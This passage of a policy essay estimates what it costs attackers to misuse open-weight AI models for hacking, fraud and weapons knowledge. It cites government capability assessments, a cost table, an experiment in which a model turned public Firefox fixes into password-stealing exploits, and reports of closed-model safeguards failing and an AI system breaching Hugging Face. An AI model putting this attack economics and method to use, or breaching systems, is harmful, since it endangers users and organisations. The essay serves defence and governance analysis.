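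*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If each attempt cost as much as one of GLM-5.2's, a success would cost $460 on average, and a 95 percent chance of at least one success would take 29 attempts, or about $1,300. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, and it could plausibly be as low as a quarter of a percent. A success would then cost about $18,000 on average, which a criminal group could still afford.

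But the simulated network is an easy target. It was built with a way in, nobody defends it, and the model starts with access to it and can set off alarms without consequences. A real company might block the attacker after the first failed attempt, so the attacker could not count on paying for 28 more.

Money also doesn't help when a model lacks the necessary ability. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs are by far the cheapest in AISI's tests, but the model doesn't get as deep into the network as its rivals. For someone who needs one success, when a sufficiently good model becomes available matters much more than what it costs to run.

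For one kind of attack, that date was August 2026. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before users receive the update, and a hacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 did this by itself and built an attack that can read users' files and steal their saved passwords as soon as they open a web page. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

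An exploit is software, so the attacker can copy it for free. The $1,000 pays for finding the flaw once, and the exploit can work against everyone who hasn't patched the flaw. Some attacks can therefore reach a huge number of victims with very little inference.

### A few good answers or thousands of workers

Other kinds of misuse require the model to run throughout the attack. The table lists estimated costs for several of these, at GLM-5.2's price of $46 per 100 million tokens except where noted.

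| Misuse | Work the model has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Getting weapons knowledge | 20 answers of 50,000 tokens each | $0.46 |
| Breaking into one weakly defended network | Ten attempts | $460 |
| Exploiting one browser release | One working exploit, by Ament and colleagues' estimate | About $1,000 |
| Defrauding a large population | A million conversations of 100,000 tokens each | $46,000 |
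| Attacking 10,000 networks | Ten attempts on each | $4.6 million |
| Running a sustained campaign | 1,000 agents for a year, at $1.56 an hour each | $13.6 million |

For weapons knowledge, the cost of inference matters less than whether the answers are right and whether the person can use them. A hacker can check an exploit by running it, so buying more attempts reliably helps. But someone who asks for a biological protocol ten times may be unable to tell which of the answers works without a laboratory and the skill to use it.

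It is also much less clear how soon weak actors will have good biological advice. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

Weak actors also don't have to wait for open weights when a closed model's safeguards fail to block what they're doing. Misuse that takes only a few questions can get through because it is hard to spot among the millions that the model's developer handles. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks with AI, mostly closed models.

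Fraud needs many more tokens, but it can pay for itself. If each victim loses $500, the operation in the table needs 92 victims out of a million people to cover its inference costs. A fraudster with $1,000 could start with about 22,000 conversations and use the profits to expand. The supply of phone numbers, bank accounts and believable identities would probably limit the operation before the price of tokens did.

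Cost becomes an obstacle for campaigns that need thousands of skilled agents. A person with $10,000 could pay for about 217 runs of GLM-5.2, enough to make ten attempts on each of 21 networks. Attacking 10,000 networks the same way would cost about $4.6 million, which only a state or a very successful criminal group could afford. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the larger campaign would cost about $119,000, but fewer of the attacks would work.

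A large campaign is also easier to notice because it needs hundreds of rented chips or heavy traffic through somebody's service. Repeated attacks give defenders examples to learn from. Still, such campaigns are more than hypothetical. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

High costs won't keep any given ability from weak actors for long. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold a year, the $13.6 million campaign will cost $1.4 million a year later and $136,000 the year after that. Weak actors would be able to carry out one good attack about half a year after the frontier, and thousands perhaps two years after that.

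### What can defenders do with the time?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic tried to lengthen this period in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted organizations through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Bogaart and colleagues also mention a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos, a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale.

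The head start lasted about five months at most. By late September, Anthropic's researchers considered GLM-5.3 also able to build complete exploits by itself. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting closed models could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. That is probably true over a year or more, but defenders were able to find 10,000 vulnerabilities in a few months.

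Pilz and colleagues suggest that even after attackers have equally good models, the richest developers could protect others by running more or faster copies than any attacker. The prices above make this plausible for hacking. Making ten test attacks on each of 100,000 networks would cost about $46 million, which a government could easily afford, and the networks' owners could give the testers source code that an attacker wouldn't have.

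Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes and tests a fix and the users install it. The Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a fix can help attackers, so a programme that finds and fixes 10,000 flaws could also give up to 10,000 hints to anyone with GLM-5.3 and $1,000. More copies of an AI can speed up the writing and testing, but installation may still be slow, for example when a hospital can't restart its machines in the middle of the day.

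People in the industry disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI system breached it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims. A technology company with its own engineers can use a new model immediately, while an organization with old equipment and no security staff gains little from a six-month lag.

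In biology the advantage in numbers may matter much less. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Even if it found a cure, people would have to test, manufacture and distribute it, which takes far longer than the lags in the table. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour the attacker and to be ready to restrict their spread.

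Gundlach and colleagues call the lag a "governance window", in which regulators deal with only a few large developers and can learn from them before everyone has similar models. They add that the lag also lets these developers build up power and influence. A longer lag would therefore reduce the danger from weak actors but increase the danger from strong ones.

### Have attacks become more common?

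The most reassuring evidence comes from polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. Epoch AI found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. If AI had already made ordinary online crime much more common, these polls should have shown it.

The cyber polls could have missed a smaller increase. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an October poll of 2,015 adults by the same partnership. If the cyber polls were about that size and a tenth of people reported an incident, a rise of almost two percentage points, or about five million people, could go undetected because of sampling error.

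The second poll also came early. GLM-5.3 had been out for only about a month, and Moonshot did not publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November. Criminals need time to build a new model into their tools, so the polls mostly cover a period when the strongest hacking models were closed and had safeguards.

A survey of individuals also leaves out attacks on companies, hospitals and governments, and data thefts that victims haven't noticed. It also doesn't show what caused the result. Defenders may have used their head start well, or criminals may have lacked something other than skill, such as ways to launder money.

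Surveys are most useful for common crimes like fraud, which affect enough people to change a national percentage. They provide almost no information about misuse that could cause widespread harm by succeeding once, because the share of people affected would stay near zero until someone succeeded.
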